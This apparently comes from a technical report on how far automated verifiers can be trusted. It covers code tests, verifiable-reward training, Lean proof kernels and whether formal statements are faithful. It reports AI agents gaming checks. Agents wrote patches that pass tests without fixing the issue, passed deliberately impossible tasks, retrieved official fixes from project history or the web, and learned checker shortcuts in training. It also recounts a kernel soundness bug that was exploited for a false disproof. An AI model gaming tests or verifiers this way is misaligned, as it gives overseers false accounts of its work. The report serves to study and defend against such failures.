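False rejects can also lower the solve rate, especially when there are few samples. In Iyengar's data from SWE-bench Verified, an agent with one attempt per task solved 32.5% of the tasks. When a model-based verifier had to approve each patch first, the agent solved 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no other patch to submit.

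### Searching with the tests in view

Unlike independent samples, an agent that can run the tests and revise its code adapts to the tests, so the false-accept rate depends on how well the agent searches.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, gave two models 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and had them try to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. With Claude Sonnet 4, a patch that behaved differently from the official fix passed the tests on 22.4% of the tasks. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. Some of these differences may be harmless. The figures are 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes.

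An agent can also fit its code to the tests without trying to defeat them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. Agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones. The gap was wider for larger programs, and its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap.

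Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent optimised its score at the expense of the real goal. But part of the gap probably comes from ordinary bugs, because making features work together is harder than making each one work alone. In either case, the visible score overstated how much of the program worked.

### Training with test results as the reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces answers, a verifier checks them, and training makes the kinds of answer the verifier accepts more likely. If the verifier accepts wrong answers, training may make those more likely too.

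When verdicts contain random errors, a correct answer earns the reward with probability s and a wrong one with probability f, and the model can still learn from the difference, s − f. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of those studies, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when the verdicts were right. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

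Verifier errors are more dangerous when a model can reliably trigger them. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers planted a fault in the verifier so that it rewarded any answer containing a particular word. The model's true accuracy was 0.6% after training with this verifier, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound one.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a checker flaw that nobody introduced deliberately. In its puzzles, a model has to find a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tests only whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so a list of which train goes where also passes. Some models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, submitted such lists, while models without that training, including GPT-4.5, did not. In a controlled experiment, training against this checker produced the shortcut. A stricter checker,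 which also required the answer to work on logically equivalent puzzles, eliminated it.

Training with weak tests does not always make a model perform worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on identical programming tasks with either about three tests per task or about a hundred. The smaller set inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and about half of the suspect programs it rewarded were definitely wrong. After 400 training steps, however, the two versions of the main model differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and training did not make them more common. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models or longer training.

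One possible explanation is that Zhang's wrong programs were task-specific, while the planted word earned a reward everywhere. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that training encouraged false accepts more when the same error worked across many prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

Developers also use tests to choose examples for later training. Rajan examined patches that had passed their tests and were then used to train an open coding model. Of 873 that differed from the official fix, a model reviewer judged 6.9% wrong. Other model reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked the cases.

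### Passing by finding the answer

The official fix for a task in SWE-bench or SWE-Bench Pro may be on the web or in the project's stored history. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information it would not have in the situation the evaluation imitates. A model may also reproduce a fix from its training data, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified.

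Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, studied such lookups in June 2026, and Jain describes the results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Cursor had a model review the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, without showing it which runs had passed. The model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. Cursor then removed the project history, restricted web access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

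Retrieved fixes account for about 55 percentage points of Opus's original score, but the score fell by only 14 points. So Opus could apparently still pass about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, either by solving them or by remembering the fix. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar proportion. A frontier model had copied the official fix on 351 tasks, and it still passed 237 of them after the researchers blocked GitHub.

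The restrictions also prevent some ordinary research, so the fall in score does not measure copying exactly. Jain notes that the size of the fall depended on the prompts, and that agents tried to find the fix more often when told to work without stopping.

Training can encourage lookups too. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin of the AI company Poolside's evaluation team describe a model in training that gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, reaching about 64%. Its results on other benchmarks did not show the same jump, and the team traced the gain to project history left in the test environment.

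In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models take a shortcut when no honest solution can pass. They altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. They instructed models to follow the written task and to stop if they found a faulty test. Since p is zero on these tasks, every pass is a false accept.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks where one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those where two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, it passed 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong expected result. It passed 92% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests under loose instructions, but 1% under the strictest.

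These rates do not show what share of ordinary passes come from shortcuts, because ordinary tasks can be solved without them. The models also date from 2025. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses 89 solvable tasks and records when an agent opens a hidden solution or reads the tests. Every recorded case is genuine, but agents may take other shortcuts that the benchmark does not record, so its rates are lower bounds.

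### Remedies and their costs

Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on Zhong and colleagues' impossible SWE-bench tasks close to zero. It also lowered scores on the original tasks, probably because models could no longer use failed tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read but not edit the tests restored those scores, though some shortcuts still worked. Hidden tests can also leak. In Cursor's study, one agent found a web page containing a benchmark's hidden tests.

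Fresh tasks prevent models from finding or remembering a published fix. Cursor takes its benchmark tasks from its private coding sessions, but outsiders can't inspect private tasks for faults. New tasks also take a lot of work, such as 40 hours each for FrontierCode, and their scores are hard to compare with scores on old tasks. Wrong patches will still pass if a fresh task has weak tests.

A sealed environment keeps an agent away from published fixes. In the set-up that Dan and colleagues use, the agent can connect only to the server that runs its model. This also cuts it off from the online documentation that developers normally use, which makes the test less like everyday work. A grader then applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project, so changes outside the patch don't count. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar set-up and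 warns that more powerful models may find ways around it.

Sealing the environment does not address remembered fixes or weak tests, so Dan and colleagues also repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. This work included 404 hours of review by engineers. The best system now passes 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. But when Rajan had a model try to exploit 100 of the repaired tasks, it found ways to pass 23 without a proper fix.

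The last remedy is a second verifier that plays no part in selecting the outputs. Stroebl and colleagues could detect false accepts only because they had kept the larger test suite out of the selection. On the harder task from the start of this section, 298 programs passed, 100 of them correct. Suppose a second verifier also accepts every correct program and 2% of wrong ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first's. It would accept the 100 correct programs and about four of the 198 wrong ones, so 96% of the programs that passed both would be correct. If it missed the same faults as the first, it would accept all 298.

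In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a second check to 4,487 passing runs from five coding benchmarks. For each patch, a model looked for requirements that the patch might violate and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the official solution passed it and another model agreed that the task required the behaviour being tested. These tests rejected 34.4% of the passing runs, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The lower figure corrects for incorrect patches that the original tests accepted, but not for correct patches that they rejected.

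Checking every patch separately is expensive, but reusing tests across patches for the same task found 72.4% of the rejected runs at 15.4% of the cost on three of the benchmarks. Running each new test on the official solution is an important safeguard, because in Rajan's study 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the official fix. An evaluator who knows the second verifier's error rates can correct the final score for them.

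A second verifier can also show when training has stopped helping. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weak model as the grader. The trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the score kept improving until the end of training. But if developers use HealthBench to decide when to stop training, they need another benchmark to check the model they chose, because HealthBench was part of the selection.

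## Formal proof: what a proof checker certifies

A test suite tries only some of a program's possible inputs, while a mathematical proof covers every case in its theorem, often infinitely many. If someone writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can check each step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

Writing formal proofs used to take years. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. An evaluator can now reasonably ask a model for a formal proof instead of one in ordinary language.

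### Statement, proof and kernel

The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A small theorem in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := hm.add hn
```

The part before `:=` is the formal statement that, for any two natural numbers m and n, if both are even, then m + n is even. The part after `:=` is the proof. It applies a result from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which holds because if m = r + r and n = s + s, then m + n = (r + s) + (r + s). Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and any new proof can use them.

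People who write proofs in Lean seldom write out every logical step. They use commands called tactics, which search for the steps, and Lean assembles these into a complete proof object for the kernel to check. In Lean's logic, each statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so checking a proof is like checking that a function declared to return a number does return one. If a tactic has a bug, the object it builds should fail this check. Lean can therefore accept an invalid proof only if the kernel itself has a fault, not just the much larger body of code around it.

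Every proof starts from axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that is not empty. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal when a construction groups them together. Authors can also declare their own axioms, and a proof that uses them is only as trustworthy as those axioms.

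An author can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof. Lean issues a warning but lets other proofs use the theorem as if it were proved, which helps while work is in progress but can mislead readers later. Lean's editor puts blue check marks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that these marks appear even if the proof relies on another theorem that ends in `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` shows whether a theorem depends on a `sorry`, because Lean records each one as an axiom called `sorryAx`.

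### What acceptance certifies

When the kernel accepts a proof, it certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, given the definitions in the statement. If those axioms include `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, the certificate is worthless. Even with acceptable axioms, the certificate doesn't establish that the formal statement matches what its author meant or that the theorem is worth knowing.

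The certificate would also be worthless if Lean's logic contradicted itself, since any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Logicians assess this risk by comparing Lean with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed in earlier work that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC remains consistent after adding the assumption that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sizes.

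Two theories can be equally consistent and still prove different theorems. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, therefore showed that Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Many famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, have an equivalent in this form. A valid Lean proof of one of these conjectures means that it also follows from set theory with the added assumption.

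A rejection certifies much less than an acceptance, because the proof may have a gap that its author could easily fill, or the checker may have run out of time. To show that a statement is false, someone has to prove its negation, and the kernel can check that proof too.

### Four questions to ask of a Lean proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Three papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Some readers concluded that the papers with code must be right, while others pointed to recent bugs in Lean and rejected the code as evidence. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded on his blog, Xena, with *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which sets out four questions to answer before relying on such code.

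1. **Does the formal statement match the claim?** Someone has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This can be quick for a Lean expert, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of new definitions.
2. **Does the code compile?** When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, on which it compiled.
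3. **Does the code prove that statement?** The theorem at the end of the code may differ from the one that the reader checked, or may depend on an extra axiom.
4. **Is the proof valid?** One or more kernels have to accept it.

The third question still matters after a person has read the statement, because Lean lets authors define new notation and run programs while the code compiles. A dishonest author could use these features to make a familiar-looking statement mean something else, or to tamper with the checking process. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator.

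Lean's *Comparator* needs a short "challenge" file from someone the evaluator trusts, containing the intended statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator compiles the submitted code in an isolated sandbox, where it can do no harm, and exports the proof as data that cannot run. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the exported theorem matches the challenge and uses only permitted axioms, then passes the data to the kernel. According to Comparator's documentation, users can optionally add a second kernel called nanoda.

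### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by answering Buzzard's four questions.

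Mathlib has a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have long understood. The exclusion of 1 is a technicality. The zeta function has no value there, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention.

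If whoever writes a proof also writes the formal statement, the proof may succeed only because the statement contains a mistake. Using Mathlib's definition removed that risk.

**Compilation.** Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 modules (the files that make up the proof) without errors. He ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and published the logs as *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained an identical export file.

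To check that the proof matched the statement, members of the community wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib. Two independently written tools, comparator and the compare mode of a newer checker called con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in the challenge. Sutherland found that the proof used only the three standard axioms. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, which would have revealed any change to the definition of the hypothesis.

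**Validity.** Several kernels then accepted the proof. The five best documented are listed below.

| Checker | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Part of Lean, written in C++ | Accepted every module and, later, the exported proof |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey's separate kernel, written in Rust | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro's kernel, written in Lean and closely modelled on the official one | Accepted every module |
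| con-leche | A 2026 kernel, written in Lean | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| con-ron | A translation of con-leche into Rust | Accepted the exported proof |

Some runs failed at first because of limitations of the checkers, which was not evidence against the proof. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps, and passed once Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one of the types in it.

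None of this required anyone to understand the proof. The people who vetted Mathlib's definition needed to know what the Riemann hypothesis means, but not why it is true, and the communities' statement leaves explaining the proof's ideas to later work.

Some mathematicians find this unsatisfying. A week before the Riemann proof, Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, discussed OpenAI's October results in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that people have verified in Lean, but calls believing them basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

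Friedman is right that someone who accepts the Riemann proof without studying it is trusting other people, such as the programmers who wrote the kernels. Unlike an expert's opinion, though, the check can be repeated by anyone with a large enough computer. Sutherland's instructions for con-leche call for about 50 GB of memory. Repeating the check still does not give anyone the understanding that Friedman wants.

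### A false disproof that two kernels accepted

A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Such bugs used to be very rare. According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them. On 22 July, the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, so people who used comparator were safe.

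The next bug was more serious. It came to light through a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance and published on 25 July. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The "disproof" contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

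De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, which no consistent system can prove. Any statement follows from `False`, so the same trick would have "proved" anything. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

The disproof relied on two unrelated bugs. The one in the official kernel involved nested inductive types. An inductive type is a definition that lists the ways to build an object, and it is nested if the object can contain, say, a list of objects of the same type, as a person's family tree contains a list of their children's family trees. To process such a definition, the kernel creates a simpler helper type. If the definition had a parameter that it never used, the parameter disappeared at this stage and the kernel never checked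 it, so an expression supplied for that parameter could break the rules of the logic undetected.

Nanoda did check that expression, but its older version had a different bug. When an expression extracted one field from a record, that version did not verify the name of the record's type. The disproof put such an expression in the place that the official kernel skipped. Neither bug alone would have gotten the disproof past both kernels.

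According to the notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Comparator did not protect against this because the faulty definition survived in the exported data. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the definition, since Bailey's project had fixed its bug about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks this timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report.

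Kumar used the bug in the launch of his company, which relies on a rival proof checker he helped write, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post about a wager on the subject. He was not trying to pass off the disproof as real mathematics, and anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. One party to the wager expects a false proof to survive scrutiny by both people and AI within a year. Such a trick would be harder to spot among 17 million lines of otherwise ordinary mathematics.

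### Is a second kernel worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist known for his work on the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the Collatz episode shows a deeper problem: Lean has to store the whole proof object so that a second kernel can check it, which can take a great deal of memory. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He knows of no case where an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

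Paulson would rather make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, which is where the Collatz bug was. Isabelle and the related systems HOL Light and HOL4 start from a few basic principles and construct such types from them, outside the kernel. This takes much more work, but a mistake in the construction cannot lead to a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step against the basic principles. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but says there have been few. For those who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or, best of all, Candle, a version of HOL Light with a formal proof that it works correctly. Kumar's company also uses Candle.

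De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, does not mention Paulson but defends independent checking. He notes that fooling both kernels took two distinct bugs and that users who kept both up to date were protected. As new evidence, he reports that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched the official kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught.

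These cases weaken Paulson's claim that second checkers have never helped, although they come from a deliberate search for bugs rather than from a false proof that someone had believed. The release notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describe one soundness bug, separate from the Collatz bug, that a malicious proof could have exploited against someone using comparator with only the official kernel; adding nanoda would have prevented this.

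Paulson's argument about size is stronger, because several of the fixes in that release concern inductive types, which he would have left out of the kernel. The Lean developers are now simplifying the kernel's logic, partly to make it easier to write other checkers.

A second kernel also helps less if it copies the design of the first. Lean4lean had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel, because Carneiro had carried over the official method for handling inductive types, so running both would not have caught the error. Nanoda had a different bug, and an honest mistake would have been very unlikely to trigger both bugs. A model that can run both kernels while it searches for a proof could trigger both more easily, because it can keep trying until something passes. Models have exploited the weaker tests used in programming benchmarks in this way.

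This concern is still theoretical for Lean. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

### Kernels with their own proofs

Breitner responded to the summer's bugs by proving that a kernel is sound. His checker, con-leche, verified the Riemann proof in about three minutes. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and its soundness proof under Breitner's close supervision.

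The proof establishes that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all the types in an accepted proof can be interpreted as sets so that every accepted theorem is true. No interpretation makes `False` true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. The result covers both the program and the logic it implements. An attempt to prove the same result for the official kernel would have failed and exposed the missing check in its handling of nested types.

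Con-leche still depends on three assumptions:

- **Set theory is consistent.** Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system strong enough for ordinary mathematics can prove its own consistency.
- **The official kernel was right about con-leche's proof.** The kernel that checked it is the one whose bugs prompted the project. This is less circular than it sounds. A bug in the official kernel would cause harm only if it had also hidden a real mistake in con-leche, and a false theorem would then have to exploit that mistake.
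- **The compiler and runtime work.** The proof concerns con-leche's source code. A compiler translates that code into instructions for the machine, and a runtime library handles tasks such as memory and large numbers. Either could introduce an error.

A fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how the last assumption can fail. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to display its blue check marks next to a proof short enough to fit in the margin of a page. The bug was in a runtime function that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel's logic. It affected every stable version of Lean up to and including 4.33.1, the version used to compile Alpöge's proof. Nanoda is a Rust program and does not use Lean's runtime, so its acceptance of the Riemann proof does not depend on that function.

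Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, addresses the same risk. Breitner had an AI write the translation, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that it follows con-leche's checking method. An error in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so if both checkers accept a proof, such an error is much less likely to be the reason. Con-ron depends on Aeneas and the Rust compiler, but not on Lean's runtime.

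Claude also helped to find the Riemann proof and to run Sutherland's checks, so it had a part in the proof, in one of the main checkers and in much of the checking. A flaw common to all three is hard to imagine, because con-leche's own proof passed the official kernel and anyone can rerun the checks. Acceptance by nanoda and the official kernel is still valuable, partly because other people wrote those programs.

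The growing size of AI-written proofs may soon make all this harder. The exported Riemann proof takes up about 62 GB when unpacked. De Moura mentions a Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current approach to external kernels does not scale that far. His team is working on a more compact export format and on ways to recheck only what has changed. If checking comes to need more computing power than most people have, readers will have to rely more on the word of those who ran the check.

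More kernels and better proofs about them reduce the chance that an accepted statement doesn't follow from the axioms, but they don't catch errors in the challenge file. Every checker could correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem, so someone still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the right one.

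## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In his post on Xena, Buzzard writes a version of it in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles this without an error, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

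Anyone who tried to prove this version would fail and would probably notice the mistake. Other mistakes produce a statement that is true, and sometimes very easy to prove, but different from the intended one. The kernel will still accept a correct proof of it. A formal statement is faithful if it expresses what the ordinary-language claim meant.

### Five ways to misstate a problem

Benchmarks for theorem-proving models pair problems in ordinary language with formal versions written by a person or a model. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) collects many cases where the two do not match.

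Some formal statements omit a needed hypothesis. One competition problem is to prove that the segments joining 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so that version was false.

A formal statement can also cover the wrong set of numbers, as in Buzzard's example. In another problem, the terms a_d of a sequence, taken over all divisors d of n, add up to 2ⁿ for every positive n, and the task is to prove that n divides a_n. The Lean version also imposes the condition on n = 0. Mathlib gives zero an empty set of divisors, so the sum is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. No sequence can meet that condition, so the theorem is vacuously true.

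Translators sometimes omit part of a problem when formalizing it. In one problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality occurs. A widely used Lean version contains only the inequality.

Contradictory hypotheses are harder to spot. In a problem about an infinite repeating sequence of letters, N is the length of the shortest repeating block. An early Lean version required that the sequence not repeat after any number of steps smaller than N, which includes zero. Every sequence matches itself after zero steps, so the hypothesis can never hold. Since any conclusion follows from a contradiction, a model could prove the formal statement in a few lines without solving the Olympiad-level problem.

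The last kind of fault arises because Lean's functions, by convention, return a value for every input. For example, 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers, 2/0 = 0 and the square root of −1 is 0. One problem asks which whole number t from 1 to 6 makes t² − 12t + 180 equal to 160. The answer is 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. If t is a natural number, Lean evaluates 4 − 24 as 0 and gets 180, so the formal version of this correct answer is false.

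Some departures from the original statement are harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. But the result holds for every vector space given the axiom of choice, which Lean assumes, so the formal version is more general than the exercise and still true. Telling a harmless omission from a damaging one takes some mathematics, and even specialists can get it wrong.

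### How common the faults are

To search for faults on a large scale, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that scan Lean statements for risky patterns. One checker, for example, looks for subtractions a − b of natural numbers and reports them only if it fails to prove from the hypotheses that b is no larger than a. Other checkers look for counterexamples or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

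The audit covered about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks in 13 released variants. It produced 4,833 findings, of which the team counts 398 as mechanically certified. Half of the certified findings are axioms that one benchmark, ProverBench, declares in its files. A model could cite such an axiom instead of proving anything. Another 79 certified findings are counterexamples.

The share of statements flagged, almost half, is an unreliable estimate of the share that are faulty. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of one benchmark, miniF2F, so the same fault can be counted up to seven times. A single statement can also trigger several checkers. Many findings are false alarms, because the checker missed a condition that makes the expression safe. When the team labelled 55 ProverBench findings by hand, it found 13 to be harmless. The checkers can also miss faults, such as the omission of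 half of the original question, because they analyse only the Lean code.

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, came closer to measuring an error rate by comparing the informal and formal statements of all 488 miniF2F problems by hand. They found discrepancies in more than half and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as written.

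Faults in formal statements can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two small theorem-proving models 20 problems with certified faults, and neither model solved any. After the team corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other two. The faulty versions had lowered the scores by including impossible problems. In another benchmark, ProofNet, many statements were weaker than the original problems, and correcting them reduced the pass rates. A benchmark can contain both kinds of fault, so its score may look plausible even if many of its problems are wrong.

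The difference can be large when a model also has to translate the problems into Lean. Ospanov and colleagues paired translation models with theorem-proving models and tested the pairs on half of miniF2F. Lean accepted the best pair's proofs for 77.5% of the problems. The figure fell to 49.2% when the team gave no credit for proofs of heavily simplified problems, as an Olympiad jury would.

### Statements that compile but mean something else

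Ospanov and colleagues also compared an automated judge with human reviewers on the same half of miniF2F. The judge approved 97.5% of one translation model's statements, while the humans approved 62.7%. An evaluator who uses a model judge to measure faithfulness therefore needs to know how often that judge is wrong.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean without proving them. They used no reference translation, because a statement can have several faithful versions. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

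Their own agent ran on GPT-5.2 and could draft translations, search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted them for only 57.7%. Sixty-seven translations compiled but failed the faithfulness test.

Three people reviewed all 67 rejected translations without knowing the judges' grades, and a majority found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. A fourth person checked 70 of the accepted translations and found 67 faithful. The judges thus seldom accepted a bad translation but rejected a fair number of good ones. Given both audits, about 30% of the agent's compiled statements were unfaithful. In a separate test, the acceptance rule agreed with the human majority on 91.5% of 59 translations by Harmonic's system Aristotle.

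The human verdicts are also open to question. Two of the three reviewers were authors of the study, and the reviewers often disagreed. In one textbook statement, a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook calls such a set a "matrix group", which implies that every matrix in it has an inverse. The Lean version leaves this out, and Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every hypothesis but doesn't contain the identity. The three reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2. In at least three other cases, Lean later showed that most of the reviewers had accepted an unfaithful statement.

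Access to Lean's error messages helped the agent produce much more code that compiled, but a smaller share of that code was faithful. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With the error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but were judged unfaithful rose from 9 to 76. The agent may lose some of a statement's meaning when it repeatedly edits the statement to remove errors.

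One of the agent's failures concerns a theorem about when a function has a logarithm. The theorem requires the function to turn every loop in its domain into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version requires only that some shrinkable loop exists, which is always true because a loop that never leaves its starting point qualifies. The condition therefore excludes no functions, and the Lean statement is false.

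Zhang and colleagues then tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt per statement and no tools. Their translations compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each model and rejected 54 translations in all. Two other model reviewers classified the rejections:

| Cause of the rejection | Translations |
|---|---|
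| The judge's mistake | 32 |
| A defective textbook statement | 11 |
| Both of these | 7 |
| A real translation error | 4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The same review procedure missed about one error in six when the team tested it on translations that people had already labelled. But some of the evidence against GPT-5.2 does not depend on any reviewer. In nine cases GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean could prove the two equivalent. In one case the two texts were identical, and GPT-5.2 graded one 10 and the other 2.

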